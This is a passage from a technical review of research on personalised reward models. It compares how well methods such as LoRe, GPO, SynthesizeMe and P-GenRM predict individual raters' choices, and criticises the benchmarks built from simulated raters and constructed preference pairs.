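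On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base model. It overfit severely, predicting 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. Most of the difference between the methods is therefore because Reward Basis Decomposition overfits less, not because it makes better use of the raters' identities.

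### When raters disagree strongly

Dong and colleagues found much larger benefits from personal models on some datasets. They compared eight methods on three datasets that differ greatly in how much their raters disagree.

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each rater sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
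| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

P-SOUPS uses simulated raters with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models act as the raters. The human raters are the five people who judged the most Reddit summaries in TL;DR. Simulated raters are perfectly consistent, unlike human raters.

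The next table gives average accuracy with the largest training sets. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a separate network to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Rater's ID before the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
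| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each rater | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned embedding for each rater | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The best personal method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The gain on P-SOUPS can't come from a better shared part alone, because each rater there sides with the majority little more than half the time, so no pooled model could get far above 50%.

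On TL;DR, a better shared model could in principle gain far more than the 4 points that came with rater embeddings. The pooled model was only 64% accurate, while raters agree with the majority 81–87% of the time, a figure that is slightly too high because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. On PRISM, Raj found that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters was about three points more accurate for new raters than one with half a billion. That is about twice the gain Lee and colleagues got from personalising.

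Most of the benefit on PersonalLLM was for three of the eight raters. Dong and colleagues report that separate models beat the pooled model by 16, 15 and 36 points for raters 6, 7 and 8. For the other five, the change ranged from −5 to +4 points and averaged close to zero. Rater 8 agreed with the majority only a third of the time, and the pooled model predicted 35% of this rater's choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. A separate model reached 71%. The model with learned embeddings, which shares information between raters, was the best on average but reached only 57% for rater 8.

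(The per-rater figures for VPL are identical to those for the pooled model. VPL may have learned to ignore the raters' identities, or the table may contain a copying error.)

For new PersonalLLM raters, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, compared with 74% for the pooled model. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing rater gave at most 75%. Continuing to train the pooled model on the new rater's choices made it slightly worse, with an accuracy of at most 73%. For the human raters in TL;DR, GPO did worse than the pooled model even with the largest training set.

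Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general abilities when a reward model adapts to individuals. They measured it with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response in areas such as safety and reasoning.

| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled, trained on P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% |
| Separate models, trained on P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% |
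| Pooled, trained on PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% |
| Separate models, trained on PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% |
| Pooled, trained on TL;DR | 87% | 83% |
| Separate models, trained on TL;DR | 93% | 84% |

On every dataset, a single model trained on the pooled choices lost more than the separate models did. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on these preference data, especially the contradictory preferences in P-SOUPS, and not from personalisation itself.

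### Researchers' tastes in ideas

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can learn a researcher's taste. Five raters, two PhD students and three language models, scored 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. The team trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's scores for 320 requests, then tested all five models on each rater's scores for the other 80. They measured how often a model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as the rater, leaving out ties.

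| Rater | Rater's own model | Best model trained on another rater | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 76.8% (Haiku's) | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.9% | 91.3% (Haiku's) | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 90.7% (Gemini's) | 1.0 |
| PhD student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% (student 2's) | 1.9 |
| PhD student 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% (student 1's) | 5.3 |

Each rater's own model predicted that rater's choices best, but for four of the five raters, another rater's model was within two points. Some other gaps were much larger; for example, the model trained on Haiku's scores ordered only 45.8% of pairs as student 2 did. Differences in taste may not explain the whole gap, because the models trained on language models' scores also received a review of the relevant literature, which the students' models did not. The two students' models had the same kind of input, so comparing them is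 the most informative about human raters.

Two features of the design favour a rater's own model. First, Gu and colleagues decided when to stop training each model by checking how well it predicted its own rater's scores on the same 80 requests they used for the test. Second, they didn't train a pooled model. As the calculation for swapped weights showed, a rater's own model can beat another person's by more than it would beat a model of the average, and it can beat another person's even when the average model would predict better than both. A model trained on both students' scores would have had twice as much data about what they have in common.

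The 5.3-point gap for student 2 is still some evidence that a separate model can learn a person's taste. The paper gives confidence intervals only for two larger gaps, and they extend about three points to either side. If the uncertainty is similar for the two students' gaps, student 2's is probably real, but student 1's could be due to chance.

### Does disagreement or the amount of data explain the results?

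The personal models that worked best had far more data per rater than Reward Basis Decomposition did. The median rater in the Community Alignment test had about 135 comparisons for training. The students in TIGER each scored 1,600 ideas for training, giving up to 3,200 pairs. Dong and colleagues don't make clear whether their sample sizes are totals or counts per rater, but even if they are totals, the largest training sets had about 7,000 to 12,500 comparisons per rater.

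The amount of data alone can't explain the different outcomes, though. With the smallest training sets, 1,000 comparisons per dataset, separate models already beat the pooled model by 24 points on P-SOUPS and 6 on PersonalLLM, but were 3 points worse on TL;DR. If the 1,000 comparisons were a total across raters, each rater supplied only 125 to 200, roughly as many as in the Community Alignment test, so that much data was enough to detect strong disagreement.

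Bose and colleagues varied disagreement more directly by creating simulated raters from PersonalLLM's reward models. When each rater closely followed one reward model, LoRe was 7.4 points more accurate than a pooled model. When raters had more evenly mixed tastes, and so resembled one another more, the advantage fell to 2.8 points. The amount of data per rater was the same in both cases. (The formatting error that Eldagla and colleagues describe was in the preparation of PRISM, not of these data.)

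More data did help when disagreement was moderate. On TL;DR, with 1,000 comparisons, the model with learned embeddings was 2 points behind the pooled model, but it was 6 points ahead with 10,000 and 4 ahead with 35,000. LoRe's published results on TL;DR are similar. For 20 new raters who supplied 50 comparisons each, LoRe predicted 66.7% of choices, compared with 64.3% for a pooled model. These results are the best signs that personal parameters can help predict human choices between texts. But neither study reports its model's accuracy without the personal part, so some of the gain may come from better shared features.

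The strength of disagreement thus explains most of the difference between simulated and human raters. It is less clear why personal models gained a few points on TL;DR but nothing on Community Alignment. TL;DR's raters supplied more data, and Dong and colleagues also trained the language model instead of using frozen embeddings. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by also training the features on the choices of Community Alignment raters with 200 or more comparisons, then repeating the test with the personal weights set to zero.

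## Do past choices or a description of the rater in the prompt work better?

A developer can prompt a language model with a rater's earlier choices, as in the psychology experiments with Centaur, or with a written description of the rater, instead of fitting weights to that rater. The model then predicts which of two new responses the rater would prefer, and can draw on what it has already learned about people.

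Past choices are hard to use because they don't include the rater's reasons. A rater who picks a short, warm answer over a long, formal one may have liked its length, its tone or its content. Simply adding similar past choices to the prompt did no better than chance in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Two more elaborate methods have the model infer the reasons.

### Inferring a persona

Michael Ryan, Omar Shaikh and colleagues describe one of these methods in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. A language model with no prior information about the user reads a prompt and two responses from the user's history, predicts which response the user chose and explains its prediction. The method discards explanations of wrong predictions. It does this ten times with random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the explanations that best help the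 model predict the user's other choices.

The model then turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user's tastes. Using the persona, it goes through the history again, tries ten selections of past choices and keeps the most useful one. The result is ordinary text that any language model can use to judge a new pair.

The check on the explanations is weak because users make so few choices. SynthesizeMe generates explanations from the earliest half of a user's choices, checks them on the next fifth and leaves the rest for the test. The median user in one of its two datasets has seven choices, so only one or two are available for checking. With so few, many of the ten candidates will tie, whether or not they describe the user correctly.

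Ryan and colleagues tested the method on their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench. It contains choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two anonymous models, and by 723 PRISM participants. The test used 89 of the Chatbot Arena users and 378 of the PRISM participants. The table gives the accuracy of two Llama models with no training on either dataset.

| What the model reads about the user | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
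|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic facts | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

For the larger model, past choices worked better than a persona. The persona worked no better than no information, and adding it to the past choices didn't help. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 points on PRISM.

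The smaller model benefited more from personas, especially when it wrote them using instructions that the researchers had developed with the larger model. With those personas and the rater's past choices in the prompt, its accuracy was 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. Personas may help a small model more because it is less able than a large one to infer a rater's preferences from past choices.

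Many of the personas were also rather generic. Ryan and colleagues asked another language model whether personas matched the sentence or two that PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. It judged that the 70B model's personas matched the user's own statement 56% of the time and a random user's statement 46–47% of the time. Most matches therefore probably reflected things that many people want, such as clear and accurate answers.

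*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to turn people's past ratings into written descriptions of their values. The descriptions kept at least 70% of the information in the ratings that was useful for prediction.

### A benchmark of contested comparisons

Ryan and colleagues selected comparisons for which personalisation was likely to matter. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, then used a language model to remove prompts on which reasonable users wouldn't disagree, such as requests for a translation. Finally, they had five language models judge each remaining pair and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. This left only 1,338 comparisons from the 33,000 conversations in the Chatbot Arena data, partly because most users had made fewer than five.

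Testing only on contested pairs makes any benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use. If contested pairs make up a third of all comparisons and personal information helps only with those, a 6-point gain on the benchmark would be a 2-point gain overall.

The selection also lowers the accuracy of general-purpose language models in particular, because it removes the pairs that are easy for them. The 70B model in the table was one of the five judges. A pooled reward model trained on choices from the same datasets is therefore a fairer baseline for personalised methods.

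Ryan and colleagues trained such a model on the unfiltered data, leaving out only the test comparisons. The 70B version predicted 71.5% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM without any information about the user. This is far better than any result in the table. It also beat three methods that learn a numerical representation of each user (GPO, VPL and PAL), none of which exceeded 61% on Chatbot Arena or 59% on PRISM, though those methods were apparently trained only on the smaller, filtered data.

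### Writing scoring criteria for each user

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed persona is too rigid, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. For each prompt, its model uses three of the user's past comparisons to describe what the user probably wants in that situation, then writes new weighted criteria and scores each response against them.

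For example, when one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the criteria included helpful, specific suggestions, worth 30 points out of 100, and accuracy, worth 20. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the criteria included a new one, openness to philosophical discussion, worth 15 points.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models to do this in three stages. In the first, the model imitated evaluations written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. In the second, it wrote its own evaluations and received a reward for each one:

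reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct

"Correct" is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. "Coverage" is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's stated wishes. If a user had stated none, a language model inferred some from their history. The last stage dropped the coverage term and gradually added more difficult pairs.

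The system can write several evaluations of a new pair of responses and average their scores to reduce random variation. It can also score the responses using the histories of similar users. To find these users, it sorts the descriptions of users' preferences into 50 groups, adjusts the groups so that they predict choices better, and picks the nearest users in the same group. The final score is the average based on the user's own history plus the average based on the similar users' histories.

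Borrowing works like shrinkage toward similar people instead of toward the whole population. Unlike ideal shrinkage, it always gives the two averages equal weight, no matter how much the system knows about the user.

### Comparison with a pooled model of the same size

The table compares both methods with pooled reward models of the same size. SynthesizeMe's personalised version is a trained reward model that also takes the persona and past choices as input.

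| Personalised method | Chatbot Arena, pooled | Chatbot Arena, personalised | PRISM, pooled | PRISM, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, 3B | 69.0% | 66.5% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| SynthesizeMe, 8B | 68.3% | 69.7% | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| SynthesizeMe, 70B | 71.5% | 72.2% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 67.2% | 72.7% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 70B | 71.1% | 73.4% | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM, 8B, averaging 24 evaluations | 67.2% | 75.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% |

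SynthesizeMe didn't improve on the pooled model. Its average change over the three model sizes was −0.1 points on Chatbot Arena (95% interval about ±5) and −0.7 points on PRISM (about ±1.7). The Chatbot Arena percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 284, so the 0.7-point gain at the 70B size is a difference of two comparisons.

P-GenRM did better than the pooled model in every case. On PRISM, its gains with a single evaluation were about two and a half times their standard error. The evidence from Chatbot Arena is weaker, and for the 70B model the gain was smaller than its standard error.

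It is hard to tell how much of this comes from knowing the user because P-GenRM, unlike the pooled model, also learned from o3 to reason at length before it scores a response. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the same model trained without users' histories, which would show how much the histories contribute.

When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. This is the best evidence that the model uses something specific to the person. Eldagla and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss on PRISM when they swapped raters' weights. P-GenRM's 57.7% on PRISM is also well below the pooled model's 63.3%, so part of its drop comes from being misled by the wrong history rather than from lacking the right one. The similar users had also asked about other subjects, which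 may have contributed to the drop.

Accuracy also rose unevenly with the number of past choices. On Chatbot Arena, the 8B model scored 59.8% with one past comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two, it was less accurate than the pooled model, which was given none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three choices are the fewest that can reveal a consistent pattern. That doesn't explain why the third choice would add 8 points and the fourth nothing, since in other data each extra choice usually helps a little less than the one before. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the true curve may be smoother.

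The benefit of borrowing from similar users is also uncertain. Averaging 16 evaluations from the user's own history with 8 from similar users gave accuracies of 75.9% and 68.1%. Averaging 32 from the user's own history gave almost the same accuracies, 75.6% and 67.7%. With 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy fell to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly below that of a single evaluation with no borrowing.

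### Recognising an author's style

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy, 93.8% and 94.6% on two datasets, with a 7B model that is given a single example from each person. But the example is a text the person wrote, and the model's task is to recognise more writing by the same author.

The datasets contain news articles by 50 authors, and emails, essays and other texts by 21 authors. Li and colleagues construct pairs and label one text "preferred" and the other "rejected" without asking anyone to choose between them. The preferred text is either another text by the same author as the example or a copy of the example with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text comes from a different author or from a language model, which sometimes imitates the author's style.

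The test had 334 pairs from five authors whose writing was not in the training data. The model was 92.3% accurate on a further 439 pairs made from blogs, interviews and chat logs, which were also absent from training, so it recognises style well even in unfamiliar kinds of text. The task is also easy for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 94.3% on both datasets without special training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same Llama model people's past choices, it predicted only 57% to 59% of the human choices in PersonalRewardBench.

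Recognising someone's style would help predict their preferences only if they liked responses that resemble their own writing. That may be true of someone who wants help drafting an email, but a person who types short, careless questions may well want long, careful answers. These results therefore aren't evidence that the model can predict a rater's choices.

### What demographic facts add

A developer could also describe a new user with facts from a registration form. In the SynthesizeMe test on PRISM, adding demographic facts to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy by 3.3 points and the 8B model's by 1.3, but lowered the 70B model's by 0.5.

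Zhang and colleagues gave o3 different descriptions of each rater and tested how well it predicted choices in a sample of PRISM. The model predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with no personal information, 63.3% with demographic facts, 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices and 64.2% with the participant's own instructions for how an AI should behave. Combining the persona, the instructions and the participant's ratings of what mattered to them gave 66.2%. Asking people what they want may therefore be as useful as inferring it from their past choices, although the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

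Demographic facts added little in Raj's analysis of PRISM ratings or in the travel data. They also explain little of people's attitudes to risk, as von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström found in *Risk Preferences in the Small for a Large Population* (2008). A representative sample of 1,422 Dutch people made 28 to 56 choices each between lotteries. Women and older people were more averse to risk on average, and better-educated people less so. But 90% of the typical values predicted from characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and wealth fell within a range that covered less than a third of the actual distribution of risk aversion.

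For one participant, the researchers could estimate risk preferences much more precisely from her choices than from her characteristics alone. Based on her characteristics, there was an 80% probability that she would value a lottery paying €25 or €65 with equal probability at between €12 less and €3 more than its €45 average. Adding her choices narrowed this range to between €5 and €8 less than the average. Another participant chose almost at random, so the researchers learned hardly anything from those choices.

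People's backgrounds were most strongly associated with how erratically they chose. The median person picked at random about 8% of the time, compared with 40% in the group over 65 with little education, income and wealth. In a reward model, this rate of random choice would correspond to the attention parameter, which can't change the predicted winner. Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated these differences from a fitted model and did not test predictions of new choices.

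In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people labelled texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. They trained an 8B Llama model to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and the person's ID number.

For raters in the training data, demographic facts improved predictions about new texts, but rater IDs improved them much more. Using both was no better than using IDs alone. For raters outside the training data, demographic facts made almost no difference.

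Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement for familiar people mainly to those with a unique combination of characteristics. For example, one dataset had only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less, so that description identified him just as an ID would. Predictions did not consistently improve for people who shared a profile with many others.

An earlier paper, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), tested whether demographic information improves a model that has already learned about the individual. The data came from 5,002 people, who each judged the toxicity of about 22 comments. The model had a separate final layer for each person. The researchers added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and as a control they also tried random groups of the same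 sizes.

Grouping raters by gender or at random did not significantly improve predictions. For women, the model scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random-group layers, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached the opposite conclusion with data from the same source. Their model predicted how offensive each person would find a text, from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.88 with the text alone and 0.79 with demographic facts. The error fell to 0.69 when they added survey answers about people's experience and opinions of online content. Using raters' ID numbers increased it to 0.92.

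But this dataset had no real IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of survey answers. Fewer than 9% of the sets belonged to more than one person, so the descriptions identified nearly everybody. If the same people appeared in the training and test data, the model could have used the descriptions as IDs. The researchers suspect that the ID numbers failed because their language model was better at using words. The survey answers may also have helped predict ratings directly, since someone who considers toxic content a serious problem may rate it more harshly. A test on new people would separate these explanations.

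All three annotation studies predict labels for single texts, not choices between two texts. A rater's ID can improve label predictions just by revealing how strict the rater is, but strictness, like the offsets in Raj's work, doesn't help predict choices. The advantage of IDs over demographics could therefore be much smaller for comparisons than for labels.

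## Do benchmark scores show what a particular person wants?

A benchmark for personalised reward models needs a record of what each person prefers. Real choices are scarce and noisy, so some researchers construct the preferences instead, from what people said they needed or from the scores of existing reward models. A model can score well on such a benchmark without any information about the person.

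### Pairs built from stated needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,830 questions from people's posts about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. (PersonalRewardBench, the set of recorded choices used to test SynthesizeMe, is a different benchmark.) Each question comes with about five criteria for a good answer, based on what the person said they needed. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two short answers to each question. The instructions for the "chosen" answer listed the criteria as things the person expected to see, while those for the "rejected" answer listed the same criteria as things to avoid.

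The people who asked the questions never chose between the two answers. Human annotators confirmed that the chosen answers met the criteria and the rejected ones didn't, giving them average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5. The labels therefore show which answer meets the criteria, which is a reasonable but possibly wrong guess at what the person would have preferred.

The table shows how often different models identified the chosen answer.

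| Model and information | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, common words only | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model, no user profile | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with profile and true criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Gemini had no information about the person when it reached 75.94%, the best result without the criteria. Ma and colleagues present this score as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation, but it measures pooled prediction, so a personalised model with the same accuracy might not be using its knowledge of the person at all.

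Pooled models do well partly because many of the criteria reflect what most people would want. One person asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor. The rejected answer suggests changing the research topic and never says whether to tell the supervisor. A model can identify which one answers the question without any information about the person. Annotators also gave the rejected answers lower scores for relevance (4.5–4.6, against 5.0) and helpfulness (4.3–4.6, against 4.9–5.0), so the pairs differ somewhat in general quality.

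The answers may also differ in style. The simple classifier in the table was based only on how often each answer used 150 common words, such as "the" and "of", yet it was right more than 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers, but several of the reward models they tested were only slightly more accurate than the classifier. However, rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so those models probably weren't relying on the wording.

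The near-perfect scores with the true criteria show that the labels are consistent with the lists. They don't show that a system could predict a person's choices almost perfectly from their history, because the criteria were specific to the question and Gemini had written the answers from them. Each person contributed only one question, so the benchmark can't test whether learning from one of a person's choices helps a model predict the next.

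Giving the models information about the person had mixed results. Adding the person's earlier posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn the question and the posts into a list of likely criteria worked better, and was often more accurate than using no profile. But that improvement could have come from listing what anyone asking the question would want. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices and tested them with and without a profile in the three subject areas. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter language model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

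### Does a higher score lead to better answers?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, a reward model picked one, and a larger language model graded the pick against the person's criteria. In a second test, the researchers used each reward model to train the small language model by reinforcement learning.

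Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the resulting answers. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship, was 0.26 when the reward models were used to pick answers and 0.37 when they were used for training. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second for answer quality in both uses. For PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were at most 0.14. With only six models, a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, though Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor.

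The rankings have been defended as reliable because each model's accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs. That many pairs makes each accuracy precise, but the comparison still includes only six models. The models also had no information about the users, so the tests can't show whether better personalisation leads to better answers.

### Raters made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, describe the simulated raters that several of the studies above used. They collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts, all from strong language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. A simulated rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of the ten scores:

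rater's score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₀ × score₁₀

Zollo and colleagues draw each rater's weights, which are positive and sum to one, at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting α controls how evenly the weight is spread. A very small α makes each rater almost a copy of one reward model, while a large α brings all raters close to the plain average, so they agree about nearly everything. The main experiments use α = 0.05, which usually puts most of a rater's weight on a single reward model.

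These raters disagree with each other more than raters made by prompting a reward model to imagine different kinds of people. A single response won a majority of the simulated raters' votes on about half of the prompts, compared with about 90% of prompts for the imagined people. Zollo and colleagues also gave the raters questions from public opinion surveys. The distribution of their answers was closer to that of the US population than any language model's in an earlier study. This is the population task, so the result doesn't show that any one simulated rater has a real person's tastes. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to depict human behaviour accurately, and they offer the raters as a testbed for developing methods.

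A method that learns shared features and personal weights has an unusual advantage on these data because each simulated rater is a weighted sum of ten scores. A model whose features match those scores can represent every rater exactly, and LoRe even restricts its weights in the same way as the raters' weights. As with planted preferences, success shows that a method can find the kind of differences it assumes, but it doesn't show that people differ in that way.

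Simulated raters also never change their minds. Dong and colleagues warn that results with perfectly consistent raters may not carry over to people, whose consistency they expect to be no higher than 0.9. We can estimate how much this matters for the test. Suppose a model correctly identifies a rater's favourite in a share s of pairs, and the rater picks their favourite with probability q. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

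held-out accuracy = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

The difference in accuracy between two models is then their difference in s multiplied by 2q − 1. In the small retest, chatbot users repeated 68% of their choices, which implies that q is at most 0.8. If q is 0.8, a 20-point gain with consistent raters shrinks to 12 points.

Inconsistency in the test choices would therefore reduce the gains reported with simulated raters from between 5 and 25 points to between 3 and 15. The gains with human raters were even smaller, so something else must also be reducing them, such as weaker disagreement between people or noise in the training choices.

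Even a higher reward from the simulated rater does not necessarily show that a chatbot has learned what that rater wants. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues showed an 8-billion-parameter chatbot up to five responses from a rater's history before it answered a new prompt. Its answers then earned more reward from that rater, even when the examples were responses the rater had liked least, falsely labelled as favourites. All the examples came from stronger language models, so the chatbot could have improved by imitating good writing in general.

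### From ranking responses to writing them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether a reward model that is more accurate on pairs also helps a chatbot to write better responses. They argue that training a separate chatbot for each user would be too expensive, and instead studied reward-guided decoding. In this method, one language model writes for everybody, but a personal reward model influences its choice of each token (a word or part of a word). The system picks the token with the highest value of

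log probability of the token + λ × reward

where λ sets how much influence the reward has.

"Policy accuracy" applies the same formula to existing responses. It adds up the values over all the tokens in each response and measures how often the chosen response has the higher total. This can differ from the reward model's own accuracy. Suppose responses A and B have total log probabilities of −40 and −44, and their rewards multiplied by λ are 1 and 3. The reward model scores B higher, but the totals are −39 and −41, so the combined system ranks A higher. Long responses also tend to be at a disadvantage because the total isn't divided by length.

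Rezk and colleagues ranked several personalised and pooled methods by reward-model accuracy and by policy accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On TL;DR, τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 depending on the size of the language model, so the method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in only 54% to 66% of pairs. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29.

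These correlations are imprecise. Only eight methods had both measures on each dataset, and random rankings of eight methods would often give a τ of about 0.3 in either direction. On PRISM, the policy accuracies also came from a single pair for each of 139 people, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The results don't support choosing a method by its reward-model accuracy, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship.

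On TL;DR, a method with a small separate network for each user had a reward-model accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%, lower than the language model achieved without any reward. LoRe's reward-model accuracy was 83% and its policy accuracy was 81%. On the full PRISM test set, the pooled reward model was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the best personalised one, PReF.

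### A test with text that people wrote

A system could rank existing responses correctly and still write poor ones, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test both ranking and writing. It uses the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. For the writing test, the model writes a title for an abstract, and Rezk and colleagues compare it with the author's title using ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. For the ranking test, the author's title counts as chosen and the title of another paper with a similar abstract counts as rejected.

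The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Word overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Author's past titles in the prompt, random | – | 47.4 |
| Author's past titles in the prompt, most relevant | – | 48.9 |

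LoRe was almost 20 points less accurate than the pooled reward model, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the authors' own. Across all the methods, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward-model accuracy and word overlap with the authors' titles was slightly negative, at −0.11 to −0.15 depending on the size of the language model.

The ranking test is a poor measure of taste, however. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often pick the right one by matching it to the abstract. That is probably why the pooled model did so well. The nearly identical overlap scores also suggest that the language model generated much the same titles with either reward model. If so, the problem may lie in how decoding uses the reward rather than in what the reward model has learned.

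Putting an author's past titles in the prompt worked best with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. It didn't help the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from showing the model what academic titles look like, and another author's titles would do that too. Rezk and colleagues don't report a test with another author's titles. Word overlap is also an imperfect measure, since authors might prefer a suggested title to their own.

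One of the study's tests was also circular, because the pooled reward model scored titles it had helped to produce. It scored 99.9% of them higher than the titles the language model wrote alone. The improvement was only half a point with the largest model when measured against the authors' own titles.

### Human ratings of personalised answers

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked people whether personalised answers were better than generic ones. Language models listed facts and preferences about real chatbot users from their past conversations, and three annotators marked which of these mattered for a new prompt. Five language models then wrote one answer using the relevant items and one generic answer, and the annotators rated their preference between the two on a five-point scale. They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better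 than the generic ones.

The researchers trained several small reward models to predict these ratings, and their predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the human ratings. The best language model used as a judge reached about 0.37. The annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.325 with one another, so the models did about as well as one annotator would at predicting another's ratings. If the target was the average of the three annotators' ratings, the models had more room to improve, because a perfect model of the annotators' shared opinion could have reached a correlation of roughly 0.77.

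Neither number measures how well a model predicts an individual's preferences. The annotators rated answers meant for other people, who never saw them. An outsider can tell whether an answer is clear or uses personal facts clumsily, but can only guess whether the user would like it.

Several language models used as judges also wrongly favoured answers that openly mentioned the user's traits, for example by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". Annotators rated such answers only 0.03 points higher on average. The models that mentioned traits most often in their own answers also tended to reward this most as judges. A benchmark that relies on such judges could therefore favour answers that only look personal.

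### A separate ranking of language models for each user

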